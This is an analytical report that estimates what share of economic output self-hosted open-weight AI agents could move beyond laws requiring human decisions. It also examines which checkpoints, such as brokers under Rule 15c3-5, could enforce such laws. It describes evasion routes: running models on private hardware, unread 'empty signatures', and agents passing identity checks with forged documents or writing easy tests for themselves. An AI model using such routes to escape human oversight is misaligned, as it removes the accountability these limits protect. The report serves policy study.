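# How much economic output self-hosted AI agents could move beyond limits on delegation, and in which sectors

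## Delegation limits, self-hosted agents and the share to be estimated

A delegation limit is a rule that caps or sets conditions on the work or decisions that people and firms may hand to artificial intelligence without a human deciding. It might require a manager to decide on a dismissal, or a doctor on a treatment, even if software could do so alone. Such rules matter more as businesses adopt AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can plan a task, use tools such as a browser or an email account, and work through many steps with little supervision. Most capable agents depend on a model that a company runs in its own data centre, and a government can order that company to refuse certain work. But developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. A self-hosted agent combines such a model with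 agent software on hardware that its user controls, so no provider can refuse the work. If a government limited delegation across the whole economy, producers could use self-hosted agents to evade the limit for some share of output. That share depends on what agents can do on private machines, which work must go through someone who can refuse it, and how many producers would break the rule.

This report uses "delegation" as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, does, to mean a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task, and so of accountability for the result. A limit on delegation in this sense leaves a great deal of AI use unrestricted. A consultant who asks a model for a draft, reads it and decides what goes to the client has kept the decision, while one whose agent takes the enquiry, writes the advice and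 sends it with the invoice has delegated it.

### Why limits are on the table

The main argument for limits comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. Firms need workers and customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers. That dependence gives ordinary people influence beyond voting and choosing what to buy, but it fades as AI replaces human labour and judgment. No single AI system has to misbehave for this to happen, because firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up. The paper warns that people could permanently lose influence over the systems they live in. Its suggested countermeasures include rules that mandate human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in specific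 domains, and restrict AI ownership of assets or participation in markets.

Kulveit and colleagues call limits on delegation mostly stopgaps and do not expect them to last, because the more potential value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that firms have the same motive, since human oversight costs money and undercuts the reason for buying an autonomous agent. If that is right, evasion should be heaviest where agents save the most, which is also where a limit would do the most to keep people in work.

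Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include only feedback that reinforces society's drift, and leave out organised opposition and social conflict. He gives no numbers, but the objection matters for any estimate of evasion, because a public angry enough to win a general limit might also obey it and report neighbours and competitors who do not. The incentive that Kulveit and colleagues describe shows who would gain from breaking a limit, but not how many would break it.

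### What the law limits now

The clearest legal limit on delegation is narrow. On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and an employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. Before it became law, the office of Sen. McNerney, who authored the bill, described it as the first of its kind in the nation. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill of the same name in 2025 that would have covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

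Other rules set similar limits. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation provides for human intervention in automated decisions about people, and Article 14 of the AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats human oversight as the safeguard that every such regime relies on.

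Each of these rules requires human involvement in a particular type of decision. None caps the share of a firm's or a country's work that AI may do. The United States has even less at the federal level. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes no comprehensive federal regulation, only a voluntary accord under which large technology companies are to "self-police". No general limit on delegation exists anywhere, so any estimate of what would escape one is conditional. The estimate here assumes a law under which a human must decide before work of any kind goes to a customer or takes effect, and assumes that AI companies obey orders to refuse work that breaks it. A milder law would restrict less work, so less could escape it.

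### Who could be told to refuse

Whether an agent can escape depends on where its model runs, and three arrangements are common.

In the most common setup, agent software runs on the user's computer but sends each request over the internet to a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private. The developer can refuse these requests. A case from June 2026 gives an idea of how quickly a developer can cut off access, although it concerned export controls, not delegation. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic could not reliably verify each user's nationality in real time,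 according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an added classifier that detects one type of prompt, blocks it and passes the request to an older model. A provider can therefore switch a model off, and it can also filter by type of request, which is closer to what a delegation limit would need. It would still struggle to tell whether a human reads the answer before acting on it.

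In the next arrangement, the model is open-weight but runs on somebody else's machines. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI sell access to open-weight models by the request. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) puts these hosts in the same class as OpenAI or Anthropic when tracing an agent to its owner, because the requests cross a vendor's boundary and belong to an account there. A government can order a host to refuse requests, but the order is less effective here because many hosts can offer an identical model, and a customer refused by one can go to another, perhaps abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes liability for commercial distributors of open-weight models, which would give hosts their own reason to be careful.

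A user can also rent a bare server from a cloud company and load an open-weight model onto it. The cloud company does not supply the model, but it owns the machine and can cut the customer off. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that such companies could notice large deployments by how much computing power they use and ask the customer for proof of compliance. That would catch a firm running thousands of agents, though it would probably miss a sole trader running two. Either way there is an operator to address, so a rented server does not count as self-hosting here.

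The third arrangement is an open-weight model on the user's own hardware, where nobody can refuse service. The developer has already published the parameters and cannot recall the copies, and the seller of the computer has no further role. Chocron and colleagues place such agents outside the scope of their tracing method, which needs a vendor's logs to search. A government can still punish the user, but it has to find them first. It could also stop developers from publishing new models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that closing access alone moves the problem to less visible and less governed places.

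The phrase "self-hosted agent" often covers both programs that call a company's model from the user's machine and programs that also run the model there, which makes the popular numbers hard to use. The best-known case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* asks for a machine with only 4 gigabytes of memory, because its standard route connects OpenClaw to a company's model with an API key, a credential tied to a paying account. Running an open-weight model locally is an optional step for readers with a suitable graphics processor, and only that step keeps everything on the user's machine. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw picks a model provider for each request according to the user's settings, so one installation can use a local model for some tasks and a company's model for others. *Governance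 by Design* (2026) estimates from GitHub traffic and package downloads that OpenClaw has more than two million users a month, but that figure doesn't separate people who call closed models from people who run local ones.

### When a checkpoint enforces a limit

Self-hosted agents have no provider that a government can give orders to, so the government has to control their work later, at checkpoints. A checkpoint is a point that work must pass to be completed or paid for, and whose operator the government can order to check or refuse the work. Banks that execute payments and pharmacies that fill prescriptions are examples. Both are also licensed interfaces, meaning that the operator can lose its licence and so has a strong reason to obey.

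A checkpoint enforces a delegation limit only if the work has to pass through it and its operator can tell, or require, that a human made the decision. Many checkpoints meet only one of these conditions. A court can require a named lawyer to sign each filing, but two businesses can agree a contract without going to court. An online marketplace handles every sale on its site, but a seller's account looks much the same whether a person or an agent wrote the listing and set the price.

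Telling whether a person or an agent is acting is the harder part. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes how banks and other service providers could turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted source, and could demand proof of human identity for high-risk actions. It also notes that agents could get through by operating a website as a human would, or by presenting forged or stolen identity documents. Even a perfect identity check would not show whether the owner or an agent is using an account. It establishes only that a real person owns the account, and the owner of a self-hosted agent is a real person with genuine documents.

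It may work better for operators to require a phone call or a personal appearance, or to accept work only from a licensed person who answers for it. These requirements add time and expense to every transaction, including honest ones. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that broad checks invite surveillance and could push everyone towards the agents of a few certified companies. It suggests limiting checks to tools for potentially high-risk activities. If governments took that advice, effective checks would be concentrated in areas like drugs and money, and most ordinary commercial work would have none.

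California's firing law does not require a third party to approve a dismissal before it takes effect. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, the labor commissioner, the state attorney general or local prosecutors enforce it afterwards. Dismissed workers are an obvious source of complaints, and an employer would gain little by running the decision on its own computer, because the worker knows who did the firing. The risk of a complaint deters producers from breaking a limit but does not block the work before it takes effect, so an estimate has to treat deterrence and blocking separately.

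### The reachable share and the expected share

The reachable share, R, is the share of output that self-hosted agents could produce without passing an effective checkpoint if every producer chose to. The expected share, E, is the part of R made by producers who would in fact break the limit. For each sector of the economy,

R = s × a × h × (1 − g)

E = R × v

and adding up the sectors gives the totals for the economy. The letters stand for:

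- s: the sector's share of value added
- a: the share of the sector's work that AI agents can do
- h: the part of that work which agents on private hardware can handle
- g: the part of what remains that must pass an effective checkpoint
- v: the share of the reachable output that comes from producers who would break the limit

Value added is a producer's sales minus what it buys from others. A carpenter who buys $400 of timber and sells a table for $1,000 adds $600. The sum of value added over all producers is roughly GDP, whereas the sum of their sales would count the timber twice.

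In a hypothetical sector that makes 10% of an economy's value added, agents can do half of the work (a = 50%), or 5% of the economy's value added. Private hardware can handle 60% of that, or 3%. Of that 3%, 40% must pass an effective checkpoint, which leaves reachable output (R) of 1.8%. Producers who would break the limit make 15% of R, so E is 0.27% of the economy's value added.

Because the terms multiply, a change in any one of them changes the result in proportion. If local models improved until private hardware could handle everything that agents can do, R in this sector would rise from 1.8% to 3%. If the government instead extended effective checkpoints from 40% to 90% of the work, R would fall to 0.3% and E to less than 0.05%. A checkpoint that covers 80% of the work but catches only half of the breaches does about as much as one that covers 40% and catches them all.

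The terms also nest, so the 40% for g is a share of the work that local agents can do, not of all the sector's work. Confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make here. Local agents can do 30% of the sector's work (50% times 60%). If we knew only that 40% of all the sector's work passes a checkpoint, R could be anywhere from zero, if all of that 30% lies behind the checkpoint, to 3%, if none of it does. R is 1.8% if checkpoints fall evenly on work that local agents can and cannot do, and there is no general reason why they should. Regulators tend to license work where mistakes are dangerous, which may well be the work that smaller local models do badly.

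The formulas assume that value added is proportional to work, so handing over half of the work hands over half of the value. That assumption will not hold in a sector that earns much of its income from land or machinery. R and E also measure output that moves outside the limit, not output that the economy would otherwise lose. If everyone in the invented sector had obeyed the limit, people would still have done much of the same work, but more slowly or at a higher price.

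The term v is a share of output, not of firms. If 30% of a sector's firms would break the limit but they are small and make 15% of its reachable output, v is 15%. It is also the least certain of the five terms, because no general delegation limit has existed yet and evidence has to come from how people treat other rules. Values for s come from official statistics, while a depends on the measured abilities of agents in general and h on those of local models.

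### Empty signatures

A producer can get around a delegation limit more cheaply than by buying hardware. It can let an agent decide and have a person sign the result unread, so that on paper a human decided. The producer can do this with the best closed model on the market. The company that runs the model can see the use but has no grounds to refuse it, because the customer claims to review the output.

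*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists four conditions for a signature to be meaningful. The person must know that they may override the system, have trained on cases where it was wrong, be able to override it without harming their career, and have the relevant information when they decide. Even willing reviewers can be misled. The same work cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and it expects such problems to be worst in high-volume settings. A clerk who signs 300 decisions in an eight-hour day, for example, has 96 seconds for each.

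SB 947 requires the reviewer to check the system's output against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate. But the duty applies only to an employer that "primarily relies" on the system, which the statute does not define. An employer could say that a supervisor made the decision and only glanced at the score.

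Empty signatures fall outside R and E because they need no private hardware and would be just as common if open-weight models did not exist. But they lower the estimate by reducing v, since a producer who can satisfy the limit with a signature has little reason to break it outright with a weaker local model. Self-hosting would therefore appeal mainly to producers who have nobody willing to sign or who want to hide that they use AI at all. In the invented sector, if the producers of a third of the rule-breaking output used empty signatures instead, v would fall from 15% to 10% and E from 0.27% to 0.18% of the economy's output, although the work would involve no more human judgment than before.

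## Software and desk work on private machines

The share of agents' work that private hardware can handle, h, depends on how good a model a person or small firm can run on their own machine. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, put more than a million questions to over 20 open-weight models and reported that small models could handle 88.7% of them. That figure is too high for h because each question asked for a single answer, whereas an agent has to finish whole tasks.

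### A million single questions

Nearly half of the questions came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts, and nearly half from NaturalReasoning, a set of reasoning questions in fields such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers added 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. Every question was single-turn, with one prompt and one answer.

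Saad-Falcon and colleagues count a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). The number of these active parameters largely determines speed and power use, while the total number determines how much memory a machine needs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, published in August 2025, qualifies because it activates fewer than 20 billion of its 120 billion parameters at a time. It fits in the 128 gigabytes of an Apple Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip, one of the machines in the study, but not on a gaming graphics card. The researchers also used Nvidia workstation cards, several data-centre chips and, for a few small models, an iPhone 16 Pro. With the same model, the phone took 37 seconds to answer a question that the Mac answered in 3.5, and it got 38.0% right compared with the Mac's 44.5%.

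On the multiple-choice tests, a model succeeded if it picked the right option. On the reasoning questions, another language model compared each answer with a reference answer. Most chat prompts have no single right answer, so a judge model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as success. Success on chat therefore doesn't show that a reply was correct or usable. The paper is also unclear about which model was the judge. Its description of the method names GPT-4o, but its list of limitations names Qwen3-235B, which would then have been comparing its own replies with the local model's.

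The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 71.3%. The 88.7% figure counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right, so a user would have to know in advance which one to ask. Some of the gain is luck. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and if twenty models all guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models know a good deal and tend to make the same mistakes, but adding a model can still raise this kind of score and never lower it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which let their pool of local models beat the best of three frontier models on three of the four tests.

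The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of reasoning questions that at least one local model answers, 88.3% in one place and 63.0% in a breakdown by field. With the lower figure, coverage across the two large question sets would be about 81%.

The growth over time is easier to interpret, because it compares the best single local model of each year. Mixtral 8x7B answered 23.2% of the questions in 2023, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.7% in 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B answered 71.3% in 2025. Part of the rise came from machines with more memory, since the 2023 model ran on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes and the 2025 model on a Mac with 128. The researchers note that rising memory prices could slow further gains.

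### Differences between occupations

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the questions into 22 occupational categories. The table gives GPT-OSS-120B's success rate, rounded to the nearest percent, in eight categories that are mostly desk work.

| Occupational category | SuperGPQA | MMLU-Pro | WildChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 73% | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Sales | 64% | 74% | 87% | 75% |
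| Business and finance | 53% | 83% | 89% | 75% |
| Office support | 45% | 83% | 89% | 72% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 48% | 79% | 89% | 72% |
| Architecture and engineering | 52% | 73% | 90% | 72% |
| General management | 42% | 76% | 88% | 69% |
| Legal services | 44% | 62% | 87% | 64% |

The categories differ by less than seven points on everyday chat. On graduate-level questions, computing is well ahead, and law and management fall below 45%. The spread is similar on NaturalReasoning, where at least one local model answered 67.3% of computing questions, 55.3% of business and finance questions, and 40.8% of architecture and engineering questions.

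The categories describe the topic of a question, not the work people do in that occupation. At least one local model gave a good reply to 97.2% of the chat questions about construction, but answering a question about roofing is different from building a roof. The mix of questions is also very different from the mix of work in the economy. Arts, design and media account for 47.1% of the chat prompts, and office and administrative support for 1.4%. Only 25 of the 500,000 reasoning questions concern office support, so the evidence is thinnest for one of the largest groups of desk workers.

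Saad-Falcon and colleagues weighted the success rates by each category's contribution to US GDP. By this method, GPT-OSS-120B's chat performance covers $20.3 trillion of output, or 69.6% of GDP, while the best open-weight model's reasoning performance covers 23.3%. They describe these numbers as upper bounds because the method counts a correct answer as automated work. The 69.6% includes output from farms, building sites and factories, where answering questions is a small part of the job, so it should not be used as a × h, the share of all work that local agents can do.

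### From answers to finished tasks

An agent that repairs a program makes many decisions in a row, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. A model that got each step right 71.3% of the time and could not correct its mistakes would complete a five-step task 18% of the time. Real agents can notice errors and try again, so only tests on whole tasks can measure how much errors lower their success rate.

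Saad-Falcon and colleagues include a small test in an appendix, with models as recent as early 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants that have to use tools, and 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, in which an agent types commands into a computer's terminal. They ran the same models on the Mac and on a server with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

| Model and test | Mac Studio (M4 Max) | Server (eight H100s) |
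|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, Terminal-Bench 2 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Terminal-Bench 2 | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GAIA | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, GAIA | 6.4% | 8.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B answered 71.3% of the single questions but finished 28.2% of the terminal tasks. The server did little better than the Mac, which suggests that once a model fits on a machine, its ability matters more than the hardware. But the gap is exactly 2.2 points in all four comparisons, which is odd for separate runs with margins of error of roughly two to four points and needs independent confirmation. On GAIA, the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 5.5% on the server, below Qwen3-30B. The difference is within the margin of error, but a bigger model would normally do better, so the agent software or its settings may also have held the GAIA scores down. The researchers call the exercise a sanity check.

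These scores give only lower bounds on h, because h compares local agents with the best agents available and the appendix tested no closed model. No frontier agent can finish more than 100% of the terminal tasks, so a local agent that finishes 37.5% can do at least 37.5% of what the best agent can. If the best agent finished 75% of the tasks, h on this kind of work would be 50%. The lower bound from GAIA is 14%, which is too low to be very informative.

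The single-turn results give a plausible upper end for h of about 90%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 72.0% across the four question sets, against 80.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model in the study. Local models should fall further behind on long tasks than on single questions, so h is probably lower.

### How far private machines trail the frontier

Both open-weight and closed models have improved since those tests. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so the four-month figure may understate the gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar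 lag in June on a different index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

The lag seems longer in skills that look more like agents' work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. Even so, open-weight models can now do long and skilled jobs. In one experiment on the list, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models commercially successful.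 They add that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open-weight model that made the Chinese developer DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

However, few people could run these models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of eleven Macs with 128 gigabytes each. A firm with a server room could run it, but most sole traders could not.

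For people with one consumer graphics card, the relevant figure is how far the models that fit on it lag behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that anyone with a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI's list has no later estimate for consumer cards, but its index allows a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model that Epoch AI identifies with a 35-billion-parameter design, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. A model of that size needs about 18 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 when it came out in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. Qwen's score is uncertain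 by several points either way, and a downloaded, compressed copy might do worse than the hosted model.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws the policy conclusion that a new frontier capability will probably be available to everyone without restrictions in less than a year. That means h should approach 100% over time for a fixed list of tasks, but it stays lower for whatever the best agents can do at a given moment, because the frontier moves too. A producer thinking of breaking a delegation limit might not care much that local agents lag behind the frontier. If the law stops closed models from working unsupervised, the alternative to a local agent is a paid employee, so the local agent only has to do acceptable work for less money.

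For software, the evidence supports a range for h of about 40% to 90%, and the estimate uses 60%. The lower end comes from terminal tasks, which tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. For other desk work, the range is 15% to 90%. The estimate uses 40%, with less confidence, because the only long tasks that test it are the doubtful GAIA ones. The 60% and 40% are judgements that assume a machine in the class of the Mac Studio, and h would be lower on an ordinary office laptop.

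### Why software needs so few checkpoints

Of the large sectors, software comes closest to needing no outside party. For example, a freight company with 30 employees might want a program that matches invoices against deliveries. A local agent can write the code, run it on last month's records, fix what fails and schedule it to run every night, using one computer in the office. Under the limit assumed in this estimate, a person would have to decide whether to put the program into use. But no outsider handles the work, so no outsider can insist on that step, and only the company's own staff could report it for skipping the decision.

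Much of this output would not show up under software in official statistics. When a firm writes code for its own use, national accounts credit that code to the firm's industry, so the invoice program counts as part of transport. An estimate based only on software companies would miss it.

App stores review each program before selling it, and a government could order them to reject programs unless a named person had approved the release. But reviewers see only the finished program, which looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. A lot of business software also reaches customers through websites instead of app stores.

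Code hosts such as GitHub, where teams store and work on programs together, have more evidence of who is doing the work. A host can see when changes arrive and how many, and an account that submits good code day and night is probably not one person typing. The host could close the account. But the version-control software these sites use also runs on private machines, and a developer who expects to be questioned can move the code there in an afternoon.

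A bank that buys software may ask in a security review how the supplier builds and tests its code, who approves changes and whether it keeps records. A government could require banks, hospitals and its own departments to ask whether a human decided on each release, and a supplier that lied would risk losing the contract. But small customers rarely send such questionnaires, and a supplier that receives one can have someone approve releases without reading them. The share of work that must pass an effective checkpoint, g, is therefore close to zero for internal code, which no customer reviews. For code that firms sell, g depends on how much goes to buyers who check.

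Software also suits weaker models because developers can partly check it with tests. A developer can have several local models attempt the same job and keep whichever version passes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues arrived at 88.7% in a similar way, counting a question as answered if any one of 20 models got it right. On most questions a user could not tell which model was right, but in software, tests often show which version works. A program can still pass its tests and be insecure or do the wrong thing, and an agent that writes its own tests may write easy ones.

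### Open weights on other people's machines

Reported use of open-weight models has risen quickly in 2026, but the figures are not evidence of self-hosting. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many different models. TechCentral.ie reports that open-weight models processed 56% of all tokens on the gateway in August 2026, up from 13% in April, and exceeded closed models for the first time. They accounted for 14% of the spending, while Anthropic alone accounted for 64%. On average, a token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much as one from an open-weight model.

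Those shares cover one company's customers, who build web products and can switch models with little effort, so they are weak evidence about accountants or estate agents. The two measures also suggest different values of h. Open-weight models are good enough for more than half of the text these developers process, yet the developers still pay a large premium for closed models on the rest, which is presumably harder or more valuable work. A token share would therefore overstate how much of the value open-weight models could take over. The spending share probably understates it, because customers spend less on cheap models for the same work.

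None of this is self-hosted use, because Vercel forwards every request on the gateway to a company that runs the model. Requests to a model on the user's own machine never reach a gateway, so gateway logs will show no self-hosting, however common it becomes.

The popularity of agent software is no better as a measure because, as with OpenClaw, it counts the use of local models together with the use of a company's models. PicoClaw, one of nine open-source agent projects that Saad-Falcon and colleagues name, needs less than 10 megabytes of memory on a $10 board, but even a model with one billion parameters needs about 500 megabytes at four bits per parameter. A board that small has to use a model running elsewhere. A direct measure would require asking firms where their models run, and firms breaking a delegation limit would have a reason not to answer.

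### How much hardware is in private hands

Even if usage cannot be counted, the stock of hardware might put an upper limit on it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match each chip's peak speed. Other producers may rent these companies' machines, but rented servers do not count as self-hosting.

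Much of the remaining 29% is not private in the sense used here. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. At 29% of the larger number, the remainder is 5.8 million. It includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rent out their chips, Elon Musk's xAI, which used the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s, Chinese companies, and a mixed group labeled "Other". Ordinary firms that run their own AI servers would fall into that last group, but the figures do not show their share of it.

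Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which describes the data behind the 71%, lists several gaps. The dataset tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The dataset leaves out chips smuggled into China and manufacturers' unsold inventory. It covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so it excludes Apple's machines. Epoch AI allocates chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of major purchases, which would be unlikely to pick up a gaming card in someone's home.

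So the 29% limits only firms that run the largest open-weight models on their own data-centre chips. A small producer is more likely to run a model of 30 or 100 billion parameters on a desktop computer, and is then limited by how much work that machine can do in a day.

GPT-OSS-120B on the Mac took an average of 31.5 seconds per query on the terminal tasks, according to Saad-Falcon and colleagues. That figure more likely covers a single call to the model than a whole task, because half a minute is very short for a job in which an agent types a command, waits for the result and decides what to do next. If it did cover a whole task, the Mac could attempt 2,743 tasks a day and finish about 770 at its success rate of 28.2%.

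Suppose a task takes 50 calls. Each attempt would last about 26 minutes, and a machine running day and night would make 55 attempts and finish 15 or 16 of them. If each finished task would have taken a person an hour, the machine would do roughly as much in a day as two people do in a working day. The graphics processor draws 268 watts, or 6.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about a dollar at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. With 200 calls per task, output drops to about four tasks a day. With a better model, it rises in proportion to the success rate.

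A data centre would do the same work with much less energy. In the Stanford tests, a data-centre chip that handled 64 questions at once used between 11 and 20 times less energy per question than one that took them one at a time, and a private machine with one user rarely has 64 questions waiting. But electricity costs only about a dollar a day, and the 39 or 40 failed attempts would matter more to a small firm. If its tasks are programs with good tests, the computer can discard most of the failures automatically. If they are letters, quotations or reports, somebody has to read all 55 to find the 15 that are fit to send, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save and returns the decision to a person.

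## Securities trading through licensed brokers

Stock exchanges take orders only from their members, most of them licensed brokers. Every exchange order from a self-hosted agent therefore has to go through at least one company that a government can tell to refuse it. By contrast, a firm can put its own software into use without any outsider handling it. If checkpoints can enforce a delegation limit anywhere, they should be able to do so in securities trading.

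### One order from a home computer to the exchange

Suppose a woman in Ohio runs an AI agent, built on an open-weight model, on her desktop computer and gives it access to her brokerage account. Overnight the agent reads company filings, and in the morning it decides to buy 200 shares of one company at no more than $50 each. She is investing her own money, so neither she nor the agent needs a licence.

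The agent sends the order through the broker's application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs exchange data with its systems, using a key that the broker issued to her account. The broker is registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and verified her identity when she opened the account. Its software checks that she has $10,000 to spend, that the price is close to the market price, and that the order does not repeat one it just received. The broker then sends the order to an exchange or to another licensed firm, which either fills it or, if the broker is not a member of the exchange, forwards it there. The exchange, which the SEC also regulates, checks that the order is in a valid form and comes from a member, then matches it with a seller. After a clearing house settles the trade, the broker records the shares in her account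 and holds them for her.

Nobody in this chain asks who chose the company. The broker's software treats the agent's order for 200 shares exactly as it would treat one the customer had typed herself. If the agent had ordered 20,000 shares, the software would have rejected the order because she does not have $1 million.

### What the Market Access Rule makes brokers block

US brokers run these checks under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) applies the rule to firms that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. These firms must keep documented controls over every order that uses their access, including customers' orders.

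The firm's financial controls must block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or an apparent duplicate. Its regulatory controls must block orders that fail any legal requirement applying before entry, stop people from trading securities they may not trade, limit use of its trading systems to approved people and accounts, and give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

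The broker has to control these checks itself. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff let a broker hand specific regulatory controls to a client only if the client is a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. The woman in Ohio could never meet these conditions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, advises firms in its *Market Access Rule* guidance to test the controls periodically, because their chief executives have to certify them every year.

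The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines "regulatory requirements" as all federal securities laws and rules, and the rules of self-regulatory organisations such as exchanges, that apply in connection with market access. If the SEC or an exchange required a human to decide on every order before it enters the market, brokers would therefore already have a duty to block orders that no human had decided on. A general law on AI would not automatically count, since it would not be a securities law. In either case, the broker would need a way to check for a human decision before sending the order, but existing controls check facts it can look up, such as a balance or a price.

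Some US exchange rules do depend on where an order came from, giving special treatment to "retail orders", which must come from individual investors. One exchange's proposal to the SEC would clarify which uses of algorithms are allowed for these orders, with attention to whether the algorithm changes the price or the side (buying or selling). A delegation limit would need a similar distinction, between choosing a trade and carrying it out. But an exchange cannot inspect a customer's computer, so it has to rely on what brokers report about their customers' orders.

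### India's identifiers for trading programs

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), regulates the trading program as well as the account. Its circular of February 4, 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), covers "algos", or orders generated by automated execution logic. SEBI later moved the start date from August 1 to October 1, 2025. In another circular at the end of September, SEBI (2025) set milestones for brokers who were not ready and barred those who missed them from taking on new retail clients for API trading from January 5, 2026. The framework has applied to all brokers since April 1, 2026.

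The circular places nearly all responsibility on the broker. When a company supplies algorithms to a broker's clients, it acts as the broker's agent, and the broker alone handles investors' complaints and monitors the API for prohibited activity. The broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm and any later change to it. The exchange issues an identifier that every order from the algorithm must carry, which leaves an audit trail and allows the exchange to halt a single algorithm with a kill switch. Tiwari (2025), in *NSE issues retail algo trading rulebook, mandates strategy registration*, reports that the National Stock Exchange (NSE), one of India's main exchanges, allows ten working days to register an algorithm, or seven if it only executes orders by a disclosed method.

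Brokers are not allowed to offer open APIs. Each client or supplier gets its own key, and the broker accepts connections only from an approved static (fixed) IP address. The client must also pass two-factor authentication. The law firm Finsec Law Advisors says brokers must log out all API sessions every day.

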